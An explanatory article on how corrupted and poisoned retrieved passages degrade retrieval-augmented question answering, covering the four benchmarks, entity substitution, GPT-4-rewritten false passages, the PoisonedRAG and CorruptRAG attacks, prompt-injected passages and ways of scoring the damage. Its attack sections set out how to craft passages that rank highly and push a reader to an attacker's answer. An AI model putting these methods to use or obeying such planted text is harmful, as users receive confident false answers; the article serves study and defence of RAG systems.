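# How Corrupted Retrieved Passages Affect Question Answering on TriviaQA, HotpotQA, SQuAD and BioASQ

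## What is open-domain question answering, and what do TriviaQA, HotpotQA, SQuAD and BioASQ test?

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering a question from a large text collection without being told which document holds the answer. Reading comprehension is easier because the system is given a passage that contains the answer and only has to find it there. Most current open-domain systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers using retrieved passages placed in its prompt. Chatbots that search the web work this way, as do assistants that answer from a company's files or the medical literature.

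Retrieval gives a model access to facts that were never in its training data, but it also allows errors in the document collection to affect the answer. Some passages are outdated or wrong, and someone who wants the system to give a particular answer can alter a page or plant a new one. To measure the harm, researchers give question answering systems false text and score their answers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. Four benchmarks recur in this work. TriviaQA and SQuAD consist mostly of questions about single facts, HotpotQA of questions that require combining several facts, and BioASQ of questions from biomedical research.

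### From question to answer

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) describes a system with two parts, a retriever and a reader, and later work kept this division. The retriever ranks texts against the question and returns the top k, where k is small. The reader is a model that extracts the answer from those texts. In the 2017 system, the retriever picked five articles from the roughly five million in English Wikipedia. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) uses short passages instead of whole articles. One of its example questions, "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", is a good one to follow through the pipeline.

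Karpukhin and colleagues prepared their passages before the system received any questions. They took English Wikipedia from 20 December 2018, removed tables, infoboxes and lists, split each article into 100-word blocks, and put the article's title in front of each block. This produced 21,015,324 passages.

When the question arrives, the retriever scores the passages against it. The older method, BM25, works on shared words. A passage earns credit for each question word it contains, more for rare words than for common ones, with a correction for length. But one text that answers the question reads "Sala Baker is best known for portraying the villain Sauron", and the words "bad guy" are not in it, so BM25 has trouble finding it. Dense retrieval gets round the problem by turning texts into numbers. One neural network, E_P, converts each passage into a list of 768 numbers, another, E_Q, does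 the same for the question, and the score is the dot product of the two lists:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Training on questions paired with their matching passages raises the right passage's score above the others, and it also gives "villain" and "bad guy" similar lists of numbers. A passage's list doesn't depend on the question, so the system can compute all 21 million lists in advance and find the ones nearest to the question's list when a question arrives.

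The top k passages, 20 to 100 in this set-up, then go to the reader. In 2020 the reader was a model that marked a span of words in one of the passages, in this example "Sauron". In a RAG system, the passages and the question go into a prompt, and a language model writes the answer in its own words. Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of BioASQ 2026* that most entrants in that year's biomedical question answering task used RAG in several stages, and that the models included GPT-5 variants, Gemini and Claude.

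Retrieval often fails even when no passage has been corrupted. On TriviaQA, the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues put at least one passage containing the answer into the top 20 for 79.4% of questions, and BM25 did so for 66.9%. These figures slightly overstate retrieval success, because a passage can contain the answer string by accident. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) gives the example of a question about the number of districts in Alabama. The answer is seven, but a passage about Alabama as one of seven states with a certain tax on food also contains the word. No step in this pipeline checks whether a passage is true. The retriever's score measures how well a passage fits the question, so a false sentence about the villain of the story can score as high as a true one.

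### The reader's other source

A language model can answer many questions without any passages by using its parametric knowledge, the information it stored during training in its parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model). *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) uses the term "closed-book question answering" for the test that isolates this knowledge by giving the model only the question.

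Even small models store a good deal of factual knowledge. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters answered 39.7% of SQuAD questions closed-book, and one with 135 million answered 11.2%. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on anonymised text, so that it would not store facts, answered 1.9%. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares models of several sizes on SQuAD and on Natural Questions (NQ), a benchmark of real Google search queries with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia. Larger models had higher closed-book accuracy. Every model did much better when given a passage containing the answer, although the relative gain was smaller for larger models.

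The reader therefore has two sources, its parameters and the retrieved passages, and they can disagree. For example, if the question is what people call solid carbon dioxide, the model may have learned "dry ice" in training while a retrieved passage gives some other name. The answer has to follow one or the other, and neither is reliable in general, because stored facts go out of date and passages can be false. Retrieval is meant to supply facts that are newer or more obscure than the ones in the model, so a reader that always relied on its parametric knowledge would gain nothing from it, while one that always followed the passage would repeat any falsehood in it. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and how much they rely on the passage determines much of the damage that a corrupted passage does.

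### The four benchmarks

| Benchmark | Who wrote the questions | Collection behind it | Answers | Size | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia enthusiasts, for quiz websites | Web pages and Wikipedia articles, gathered afterwards | Mostly names of people, places and things | 95,956 questions (110,495 unfiltered) | "What is solid CO2 commonly called?" (dry ice) |
| SQuAD (version 1) | Crowdworkers looking at one paragraph | 536 Wikipedia articles | A span of words from the paragraph | 107,785 questions | "What causes precipitation to fall?" (gravity) |
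| HotpotQA | Crowdworkers looking at two paragraphs | Opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles | A span of words, or yes/no | 112,779 questions | "Lenny Young is a collaborator on the stop motion film released in what year?" (2000) |
| BioASQ | Biomedical experts | PubMed abstracts | Yes/no, factoid, list or summary | 6,009 questions in 2026 | "Which antiepileptic drug is most strongly associated with spina bifida?" (valproate) |

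Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built TriviaQA by taking questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and then collecting evidence for them. They sent each question to Bing, discarded trivia sites from the results, downloaded the top ten remaining pages, and added the Wikipedia articles on whatever the question mentioned. Then they dropped every document that lacked the answer string, which left about six per question. A document that contains the string may not support the answer, and a human annotator found enough evidence for only 75% to 80% of the questions in a sample. The web pages tend to repeat an answer several times, whereas Wikipedia usually states a fact once.

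SQuAD, by contrast, started with the text. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, showed crowdworkers a paragraph from Wikipedia and asked them to write up to five questions about it and highlight each answer in the text. The answers are more varied than quiz answers. About a third are names, nearly another third are ordinary noun phrases such as "property damage", and a fifth are dates and numbers. The team told workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting, but the questions still reuse wording from the paragraphs. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *MultiReQA*, measured the word overlap between questions and the sentences that answer them at 43% for SQuAD, against 29% for HotpotQA, 26% for TriviaQA and 23% for BioASQ.

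Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) designed *HotpotQA* around multi-hop questions, which no single passage can answer. Questions that one passage can answer are called single-hop. They followed hyperlinks between Wikipedia articles, showed crowdworkers the opening paragraphs of a linked pair, and asked for a question that needed both. For example, one question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the release of the band's album "Apple". The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and a paragraph on another album, "Return to Olympus", names his earlier band, Malfunkshun. Other questions compare two things, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. Yang and colleagues judged 18,089 questions to be mostly single-hop and used them only for training. A manual check put the multi-hop share of the development set,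 which most researchers test on, at 92%.

HotpotQA has two settings. In the distractor setting, the system receives ten paragraphs in random order: the two that the question writer saw and eight distractors, which look relevant but do not contain the answer. The distractors are unaltered Wikipedia paragraphs that Yang and colleagues found by using the question as a search query. In the full-wiki setting, the system must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles itself.

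BioASQ is an annual competition that began in 2012, and its question set grows every year. *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023) reports that 21 experts from European universities, hospitals and research institutes had written questions based on their own work. An expert searches PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, picks articles that contain enough information to answer the question, marks the relevant sentences and writes the answer from those sentences alone. Since 2016 the competition has used only the abstracts. The experts avoid questions that are controversial or have no clear answer in the literature, so a false abstract in a BioASQ experiment usually contradicts settled knowledge.

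BioASQ has four types of question. A yes/no question is one like "Do CpG islands colocalise with transcription start sites?" The answer to a factoid question is a single entity, such as the virus that causes infectious mononucleosis, and the answer to a list question is several, such as the Raf kinase inhibitors. A summary question, such as how the drug dabigatran affects a clotting test, needs a short text. Every question also has an "ideal answer", a paragraph in the expert's words. Nentidis and colleagues counted 6,009 questions in 2026: 1,606 yes/no, 1,766 factoid, 1,201 list and 1,436 summary.

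### Taking the passage away

TriviaQA and SQuAD began as tests of reading comprehension. Discarding the documents and keeping the questions and answers is enough to turn such a test into an open-domain one. Chen and colleagues did this with SQuAD's development questions, and Lee and colleagues did it with TriviaQA. HotpotQA had its full-wiki setting from the start, and BioASQ has long required systems to find the relevant articles as well as answer the questions.

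TriviaQA questions lose little when the accompanying text is removed, since quiz questions have to make sense on their own. SQuAD questions lose more. "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" has one answer beside a paragraph about a particular university, but without the paragraph it could refer to hundreds of faculties. Lee and colleagues print another SQuAD question as a sample, about which automobile club besides the one in Southern California "chose to simplify the divide", with no indication of what was divided. Karpukhin and colleagues note that the share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD fell from above 80% to below 40% once systems had to search for the paragraph. Ambiguity accounts for some of that drop and failed searches for the rest, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

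Lee and colleagues also objected that all of SQuAD comes from 536 articles, so a retriever trained on it learns from a very unrepresentative sample of Wikipedia. They advised researchers to stop using it for open-domain systems, but it remains in use. Because SQuAD's questions repeat words from their paragraphs, word matching works unusually well on it. Of the five benchmarks that Karpukhin and colleagues tried, SQuAD was the only one on which BM25 beat their dense retriever.

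BioASQ is hard to search partly because its biomedical vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's. Gangi Reddy, Yadav and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Retrieval Models with Synthetic Pre-Training*, searched 37.4 million passages from PubMed abstracts for answers to 1,092 BioASQ factoid questions. BM25 found a passage with the answer in its top 20 for 42.1% of the questions, and a dense retriever trained on Natural Questions did so for 34.7%. They attribute part of the dense retriever's difficulty to vocabulary, since the lists of the 10,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia and in the biomedical passages overlap by only 17%.

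### One name, several tests

Studies that name the same benchmark often use different versions of it. One common source is the MRQA 2019 competition, which put 18 datasets into one format (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019, *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*). Each example has a question, a text of at most 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an answer that appears word for word in the text. The competition's TriviaQA is the web version, with documents from Bing. Its HotpotQA has the two original paragraphs and no distractors. Its BioASQ keeps only abstracts that contain the exact answer and pairs each one with its question as a separate example, so the 1,504 development examples cover fewer than 1,504 questions.

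Some biomedical studies keep only the yes/no questions of BioASQ, on which random guessing is right about half the time. The MRQA format largely excludes those questions, so two results reported on BioASQ may share almost no questions. SQuAD also has a second version, which adds 53,775 questions that cannot be answered from the paragraph, according to *Question Answering Survey* (2021). Some studies also use only a sample of a dataset's questions. *KGCaRe* (2026), for instance, uses 500 of the 7,405 development questions in HotpotQA.

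### Exact match and F1

Two scores are standard for short answers, and both go back to Rajpurkar and colleagues. Exact match is the share of answers that are identical to a reference answer once articles and punctuation are gone. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision P, the share of the system's words that are in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that the system produced:

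F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In one SQuAD case, the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the answer being scored is "monsoon trough". Exact match is zero. F1 ignores "the", which leaves four words in the reference and two in the answer, both of which appear in the reference. Precision is therefore 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.67. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. TriviaQA adds Wikipedia's alternative names for an entity to its list of references. BioASQ uses its own scores. Its "macro F1" for yes/no questions averages over the yes cases and the no cases and doesn't measure shared words, and experts grade the ideal answers by hand.

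Exact match gives no credit to correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. People scored only 77.0% on SQuAD by exact match and 86.8% by F1, mostly because their answers left out or added phrases, as in the monsoon example. F1 can give too much credit to wrong answers that share words with the reference, which matters more when passages are false. If the reference is "19 October 1512" and a corrupted passage leads the reader to answer "19 October 1521", two of the three words match, so the wrong date scores 0.67, the same as the acceptable answer "monsoon trough".

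## What is a corrupted passage, and how does one reach the model?

A corrupted passage is a retrieved passage that someone has made false or misleading. Researchers often test corrupted passages alongside true but useless ones, because useless text can also lead the model to a wrong answer. The table below gives short invented examples, ordered from least to most harmful, for the TriviaQA-style question "Who painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel?" An unaltered passage might read "Michelangelo painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel between 1508 and 1512 for Pope Julius II."

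| Kind of passage | Invented example | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | "The Dnieper flows south through Belarus and Ukraine to the Black Sea." | True but unrelated |
| Distractor | "Botticelli and Perugino painted frescoes on the walls of the Sistine Chapel in the early 1480s." | True and on topic, but without the answer |
| Counterfactual passage made by swapping the answer | "Amelia Earhart painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel between 1508 and 1512 for Pope Julius II." | One name is false and the rest is unchanged |
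| False passage written by a language model | "Julius II had already hired Raphael to decorate his apartments, and in 1508 he gave him the chapel ceiling too. Raphael and his pupils finished it in four years." | The false claim comes with details that support it |

In passages built for an attack, the attacker optimises the text so that the retriever ranks it highly for a chosen question, or fills it with instructions to the reader instead of false facts.

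The order is approximate because it comes from separate experiments with different models. One study, *Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covers much of the range. It gave reader models ten passages at a time for questions from NQ and HotpotQA, and varied how many were bad and in what way. Passages with a swapped answer did the most damage and irrelevant passages the least. When only one of the other kinds of bad passage was present, accuracy did not collapse until about 90% of the passages were bad. Terms differ between studies, and *Magic Mushroom* uses "distracting noise" for passages with a swapped answer, not for distractors in the usual sense.

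### Random text and distractors

Evidence that random text can improve accuracy is mixed. *The Power of Noise* (2024) added random Wikipedia passages to the passage containing the answer and found that accuracy did not fall, and in some settings rose by as much as 35%. *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) could not clearly replicate this on another benchmark, where extra passages lowered correctness regardless of how similar they were to the question.

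Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, traced much of the benefit of random text to the original experiment's setup, which used compressed models with 7 billion parameters and cut every answer off after 15 tokens. They reproduced the benefit under those conditions. With ordinary chat formatting and a 100-token limit, the models did better without random text than they had before, and the benefit shrank or vanished. Many of the original errors were truncated or malformed answers. Random text therefore looks fairly harmless, but there is little reason to add it on purpose.

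Distractors do more damage, and some do much more than others. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this by giving a model a question q and a single passage p that did not contain the answer. They told the model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer, if the passage was no help. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

DE_q(p) = 1 − P(abstain | q, p)

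A score near 0 means the model treats the passage as useless, and a score near 1 means it almost always answers from the passage. Amiraz and colleagues classed passages above 0.8 as hard distractors and passages below 0.2 as weak ones. They put each kind next to the passage with the correct answer and tested seven open models on NQ. With the correct passage alone, accuracy was between 78.5% and 84.1%. Adding a weak distractor lowered accuracy by between half a point and about five points, and adding a hard one lowered it by 6 to 11 points. Model size helped only partly, as the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, still fell from 81.1% to 75.2%.

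Some of these distractors were close to being false passages. Besides retrieving real text, Amiraz and colleagues had a language model write passages that mention a wrong answer while denying it or calling it uncertain. For a question about which film features the song "On the Road Again", the correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor described *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular but mistaken answer, and a model with 3 billion parameters still gave that answer.

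Better search still returns distracting passages. The useless passages that a retriever ranked highest were the most distracting, and those near the top were even more distracting after a reranker, a second model, re-sorted the results. This makes sense because a passage has to look very much like an answer to get past both stages. Distraction scores also correlated across models, so a passage that distracts one model will probably distract another.

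### Swapping the answer

Researchers usually make counterfactual passages, which state a wrong answer in place of the right one, by entity substitution. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) describes this as the most popular way to test question-answering models on passages that contradict what the models learned in training. Most later studies adopted the version in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). One example in that paper asks whom the United States fought in the First World War and gives a passage stating that the country declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917.

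The method starts with a question q, its answer a, and a passage c that contains the answer.

1. Software that recognises names checks whether a is a person, a date, a number, an organisation or a location. If it is none of these, the question is dropped.
2. The experimenter picks a substitute, a′. The most common rule is to draw another answer of the same type at random from the same dataset. In the example this gives Taiwan.
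3. The software replaces every mention of a in the passage with a′, which produces a new passage, c′. It now says that the United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917.

Substitute names can also be drawn according to how often people view their Wikipedia pages, to test whether famous names are more persuasive. Using an answer of the wrong type makes the passage deliberately nonsensical, for example by saying that the United Nations guards the gates of heaven. Replacing "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", another name for the same person, keeps the passage true and serves as a control.

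Longpre and colleagues were testing whether readers use the passage or fall back on memorised answers, so they treated Taiwan as the right answer to the altered example. In a study of corrupted passages, the same answer to the same text counts as an error.

The swaps are mostly readable. Human graders found the answer grammatical in 84% of passages altered by the random same-type rule, compared with 98% of the originals. When people marked the answer themselves, they picked the substituted answer 82% of the time in altered passages and the original answer 91% of the time in unaltered ones.

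A bigger limitation is that the method works only on answers that are named entities, dates or numbers. It can't replace "dry ice", the answer to the TriviaQA question about solid carbon dioxide, and it should work on only about half of the answers in SQuAD. The yes/no questions in HotpotQA and BioASQ have no such answer to swap, and the five types do not include drugs, genes or diseases.

In *Why So Gullible?* (2023), Hong, Kim and colleagues report that the software found no usable entity in the answers to 51% of TriviaQA questions and 35% of NQ questions in the development sets. For their test sets, they kept only questions with at least one passage that they could alter among the top five. They could alter about 67% of all passages retrieved for those questions on TriviaQA and 51% on NQ. An alterable passage has to contain the answer, so the difference comes from TriviaQA's higher answer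 redundancy, the number of separate passages that state the correct answer. Results from entity substitution on TriviaQA therefore describe only about half of its questions, and for those questions the retriever tends to find several passages with the right answer.

Swapping can also make a passage inconsistent. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a passage names Roy Raymond as the founder of Victoria's Secret and mentions his wife, Gaye Raymond. The swap changes the founder to Patrick Denham but leaves his wife as Gaye Raymond. They found such mismatches in 27.5% of the swapped passages they checked. A random draw can occasionally pick the same person under another name, such as Mark Twain for Samuel Clemens, which leaves the passage true. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* notes that a swap can break a passage's grammar and that this alone can lower accuracy.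 Some of the measured harm may therefore come from awkward text rather than the false claim.

### False passages written by a language model

A language model can avoid these mismatches by changing the rest of the passage to fit the false answer. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite passages, at about the original length, so that they still answered the question but no longer supported the correct answer. They found no mismatches in a sample of 146 rewritten passages. GPT-4 had made small edits around the answer in 45% of the sample, swapped the entity and adjusted the context to match in 24%, rewritten most of the text in 22%, and added sentences to justify the new answer in 9%.

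Passages rewritten by GPT-4 lowered accuracy more than passages altered by entity substitution. On a sample of 256 NQ questions, GPT-3.5 scored 50.4% by exact match with five clean passages, 22.7% when entity substitution had altered 35% of the passages, and 16.0% when GPT-4 had rewritten the same share. Only about half of the passages contained the answer in the first place, so altering 35% of all passages meant that roughly three quarters of those that had stated the right answer now stated a wrong one.

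### Into the prompt or into the collection

Experimenters deliver corrupted passages in two ways, and the results answer different questions.

The simpler way is to put the passage straight into the prompt, which tests the reader alone. Longpre and colleagues ignored the retriever at test time and gave the reader either the true passage or its altered copy. Hong and colleagues ran a retriever first and then altered some of its results, so the false versions kept the ranks of the originals. Inserting passages directly gives researchers precise control over how many are false and where they appear in the prompt, but it assumes that the false text would have reached the reader. Altering a passage can also remove a true statement at the same time as it adds a false one.

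The alternative is to plant the passage in the collection, where the retriever may or may not find it. A passage planted this way to influence the answer to certain questions is called a poisoned passage. The true passages stay in the collection, although the planted ones may push them out of the top k. This design is closer to a real attack because many RAG systems draw on sources that outsiders can edit, such as Wikipedia, or on web pages that anyone can publish. An employee could also add a document to a company's files. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. However, a failed attack is harder to interpret, since the retriever may have missed the passage or the reader may have received it without giving the attacker's answer.

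Zou and colleagues used both designs. For the reader alone, they fixed the number of poisoned passages among the five in the prompt and measured the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of questions on which the system gives the answer chosen by the attacker. On NQ the results were:

| Poisoned passages out of five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |

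One false passage among four ordinary ones changed the answer to nearly half of the questions. Not all four ordinary passages contained the right answer, so this did not test one false statement against four true ones.

### The two conditions for a successful attack

When the passage has to get through the retriever as well, Zou and colleagues set out two conditions. Suppose an attacker wants the system to answer question Q with a false answer R. The clean collection is D, the set of planted passages is Γ, and E(Q; D ∪ Γ) stands for the top k passages that the retriever returns from the two combined. The attack works if

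LLM(Q; E(Q; D ∪ Γ)) = R

The retrieval condition is that a planted passage must be in that top k, since otherwise it never reaches the reader. The generation condition is that the passage must make the reader give R as its answer. Zou and colleagues check this by giving a model the passage alone, reasoning that a passage that fails by itself is unlikely to succeed among others.

A passage can meet one of the two conditions and fail the other. Repeating the question produces the closest match to it but gives the reader no false answer. A fluent passage that states a false answer may mislead the reader and still rank too low for the retriever to return it. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each passage from two parts, one to match the question and the other to state the false answer.

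Zou and colleagues' main experiment used 100 questions from NQ, which the system answered correctly 70% of the time before the attack. GPT-4 proposed a wrong answer to each question and wrote short false texts supporting it. The researchers planted five passages per question in a collection of 2,681,468 texts, and the retriever returned five passages for each question. The reader, Google's PaLM 2, gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Seven other readers, including GPT-4, did so for 88% to 97% of the questions. With a larger collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 95% of the time.

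Removing one part at a time shows that both matter. Passages that matched the question but made no false claim filled all five places in the results, but the ASR was 3%. Passages that made the false claim but had no text to match the question took 48% of the places, and the ASR was 69%. Strings of random characters, optimised only for retrieval, took 99% of the places but produced the chosen answer 1% of the time.

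Five poisoned passages among millions were enough to produce the 97% figure because the size of the collection matters little once the retriever has chosen what to return. With the complete attack, 96% of the passages that reached the reader were poisoned, so it rarely received the correct answer. When Zou and colleagues had the retriever return more than five passages, the extra ones were clean and the ASR fell. The attack also failed at times because GPT-4 included the correct answer in the false text it wrote. One such text said that people now call the acetate ion the sulfate ion, and the reader, GPT-3.5, answered "acetate ion".

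### One poisoned passage instead of five

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that allowing an attacker five passages per question is unrealistic, because planting more passages takes more resources and makes discovery more likely. They tested 50 NQ questions in a system with no planted passages. For most questions, fewer than three of the top five retrieved passages supported the correct answer, so five planted passages would easily outnumber the true ones.

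With one planted passage per question, PoisonedRAG reached an ASR of 52% to 69% on NQ, depending on which of four GPT models was the reader. The planted passage reached the top five 99% of the time, but the reader now also received other evidence and often followed it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues then tested their own attack, CorruptRAG, whose passages assert the false answer and dismiss the correct one as out of date. A single such passage raised the ASR to between 85% and 97%. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also limits the attacker to one document per question.

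An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means planting an instruction for the reader to give a certain answer, without any false evidence to support it. With one passage per question, this reached an ASR of 67% to 85% in experiments by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. However, these instructions are easier to spot. A detector based on a language model caught 95% of them but only 10% of the CorruptRAG passages, which read more like ordinary claims.

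### What the attacker has to know

All of these results depend on what the attacker knows in advance. An attack is white-box if the attacker can inspect the system's internals and black-box if not. In these studies, the difference is mainly whether the attacker can inspect the retriever. PoisonedRAG has both versions. The white-box version uses the retriever's parameters to adjust the passage until its list of numbers is as close as possible to the question's.

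This extra knowledge made little difference on NQ. The share of poisoned passages in the results rose from 96% to 100%, and the ASR with PaLM 2 stayed at 97%. Both versions assume that the attacker cannot read the collection or query the reader. CorruptRAG works without access to the retriever but needs the correct answer, which an attacker could get by asking the system beforehand.

Knowing the question is a more demanding assumption, because people ask for the same fact in many ways. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each question after they had planted the passages. On NQ, this lowered the share of poisoned passages in the results from 96% to 83% and the ASR from 97% to 87%. The attacker therefore has to predict what someone will ask, but not the exact wording. The retriever can also return a planted passage for a question it wasn't written for. For example, it returned one about the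 number of Death Stars in *Star Wars* for a question about how many seasons *The Clone Wars* has.

Other attacks target questions that the attacker has not seen. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes several that optimise passages against a sample of likely questions. One of them, GASLITE, uses the retriever's internals to make a passage rank highly for unseen questions about a given concept. *MIRAGE* (2025) describes an attack that requires neither the exact question nor access to the retriever's internals. It generates likely questions by simulating different kinds of users.

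## How is the damage measured?

Researchers measure damage by comparing a system's answers with and without corrupted passages. They differ over which baseline to use, which questions to include and which answers to count as failures, so the same answers can produce very different figures. In the following invented example, a system answers the same 100 questions three times.

| Condition | Right answers | Symbol |
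|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 50 | K |
| Clean passages | 80 | C |
| Corrupted passages | 35 | A |

With corrupted passages, the system makes 65 errors. In 45 of them it gives the attacker's answer (T), in 10 it abstains, and in the other 10 it gives a different wrong answer. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) includes a real example of a different wrong answer. When asked which festival in Jharkhand, India, is associated with cattle worship, the system answered "Govatsa Dwadashi". The correct answer was Sohrai, and the attacker's answer was Pongal.

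Some of the measures also depend on which answers changed. Of the 50 questions that the system can answer without retrieval, it still answers 28 correctly with corrupted passages (S). Of the 80 that it answers correctly with clean passages, it still answers 33 correctly with corrupted ones.

### Five measures of the same answers

With N as the number of questions, the five main measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
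|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | A / N | 35% |
| Drop from clean accuracy | (C − A) / N | 45 points |
| Drop from the no-retrieval baseline | (K − A) / N | 15 points |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | T / N | 45% |
| Parametric override rate | (K − S) / K | 44% |

Accuracy under attack is the closest to what a user would experience, but a weak system has low accuracy even without an attack. The drop from clean accuracy accounts for this. Here it is 45 points, which is more than half of the system's right answers. The drop from the no-retrieval baseline is only 15 points, because clean passages had raised accuracy 30 points above that baseline. An operator deciding whether to switch retrieval off would want this last figure.

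The ASR of 45% matches the 45-point drop only by coincidence. The ASR excludes the 10 abstentions and the 10 unrelated mistakes, and it can include questions that the system also got wrong with clean passages.

Both drops are net figures. With corrupted passages, the system missed 47 of the 80 questions it had answered correctly with clean ones, but it got 2 others right, for a net drop of 45. Compared with the no-retrieval baseline, it lost 22 questions and gained 7, for a net drop of 15. Gains are possible because true passages often accompany the false ones.

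The parametric override rate counts only the losses, 22 out of 50. Yigit-Sert (2026) proposed it in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, reasoning that passages can't be blamed for an error on a question the model could not answer without them. However, clean passages can also make a model drop a right answer. Yigit-Sert tested models on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. With three false passages per question, GPT-4o lost 56.8% of the questions it had known and Llama 3.1 lost 56.3%. With three ordinary Wikipedia passages, they still lost 37.8% and 41.7%, which Yigit-Sert suggests was partly due to noisy or incomplete passages. Most of the override therefore occurred without any deliberate falsehood, so the rate means little without a clean control. In the invented example, clean passages could account for up to 20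 of the 22 losses, since the system made 20 errors with them.

*No-degradation rate*, a less strict measure from *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), is the share of questions on which the system does at least as well with retrieval as without. In the example it is 78%, but the system got 43 of those 78 questions wrong both with and without retrieval.

The choice of measure can also change which model looks most robust. *LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering* (Bondarenko and Viehweger, 2024) tested four models on 2,400 BioASQ questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy under attack, 19.1%, and the smallest drop from its accuracy with correct passages. Mixtral had the smallest drop from the no-retrieval baseline, 38.5 points, and Llama 3.1 had the lowest ASR, 61.8%. The paper's ASR counts questions that a model answered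 correctly without passages and wrongly under attack, whatever the wrong answer was. By that definition, the invented system has 22 failures instead of 45. The models were close together on most of these measures, and some of the ASR figures do not fit the accuracies in the same table, so the results do not reliably show which model is most robust.

Four of the five measures do not distinguish an abstention from a confident false answer, and the fifth, ASR, leaves abstentions out. A system that left all 65 questions unanswered would have the same accuracy under attack as one that gave 65 false answers, though it would do far less harm. One remedy is a score that adds abstentions to right answers. *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses such a score, but treats every passage as true. The invented system would get 45% on this score.

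### Filtering the questions first

Many studies drop some questions before the attack, usually because an attack can't spoil an answer that was already wrong. The filter changes the measured accuracy even when the system and its answers stay the same. In the invented example, accuracy under attack is 35% over all questions, 41% (33 of 80) over the questions the system answered correctly before the attack, and 56% (28 of 50) over those it answered correctly without retrieval.

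Filtering out the questions a system answers incorrectly before the attack sets its baseline at 100%. Accuracy can then only fall, because no wrong answers remain for the system to correct. The filter also keeps lucky guesses, so if the model's answers vary between runs, some of the loss would appear even without an attack. The remaining questions are also easier than average for that model. A fall from 100% to 56% in a filtered study and a fall from 80% to 45% in an unfiltered one can therefore describe the same system, and readers need the original counts to compare them.

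Comparing models is harder still, because each model answers a different set of questions correctly without the passages. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version of the override rate called the misleading rate, the share of these known questions on which the model switches to the particular false answer in the passage. In one test, models were told to treat documents as the main authority and given altered evidence for 1,000 questions from US medical exams. The misleading rate was 21.4% of 912 known questions for GPT-5.6 and 44.2% of 541 for Mistral-7B. The false passages therefore replaced about 195 right answers from GPT-5.6 and about 239 from Mistral-7B, so Mistral-7B's rate was about twice as high but its count was only about 23% higher.

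Zhou and colleagues also report clean accuracy, but over all the questions. They warn against subtracting one figure from the other because the two are calculated over different sets of questions. They recommend that studies report how many questions each model could already answer, how often it gave the false answer, and how its answers to the same questions changed between clean and altered evidence.

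### When the false answer counts as correct

Studies of faithfulness measure whether a model follows the text it is given. When a passage is counterfactual, they count its false answer as the correct one, as Longpre and colleagues did.

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) contains 99,094 examples built from SQuAD and TriviaQA by entity substitution. One SQuAD question asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared at Lourdes in 1858. The original answer is Saint Bernadette Soubirous, but the altered passage and the answer key both name Kiyomori. "Kiyomori" is therefore marked correct and "Saint Bernadette" wrong, whereas a poisoning study would do the reverse.

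Part of the benchmark in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) works the same way. It combines ordinary passages from HotpotQA and SQuAD with counterfactual passages from another dataset, and the model is supposed to follow both kinds.

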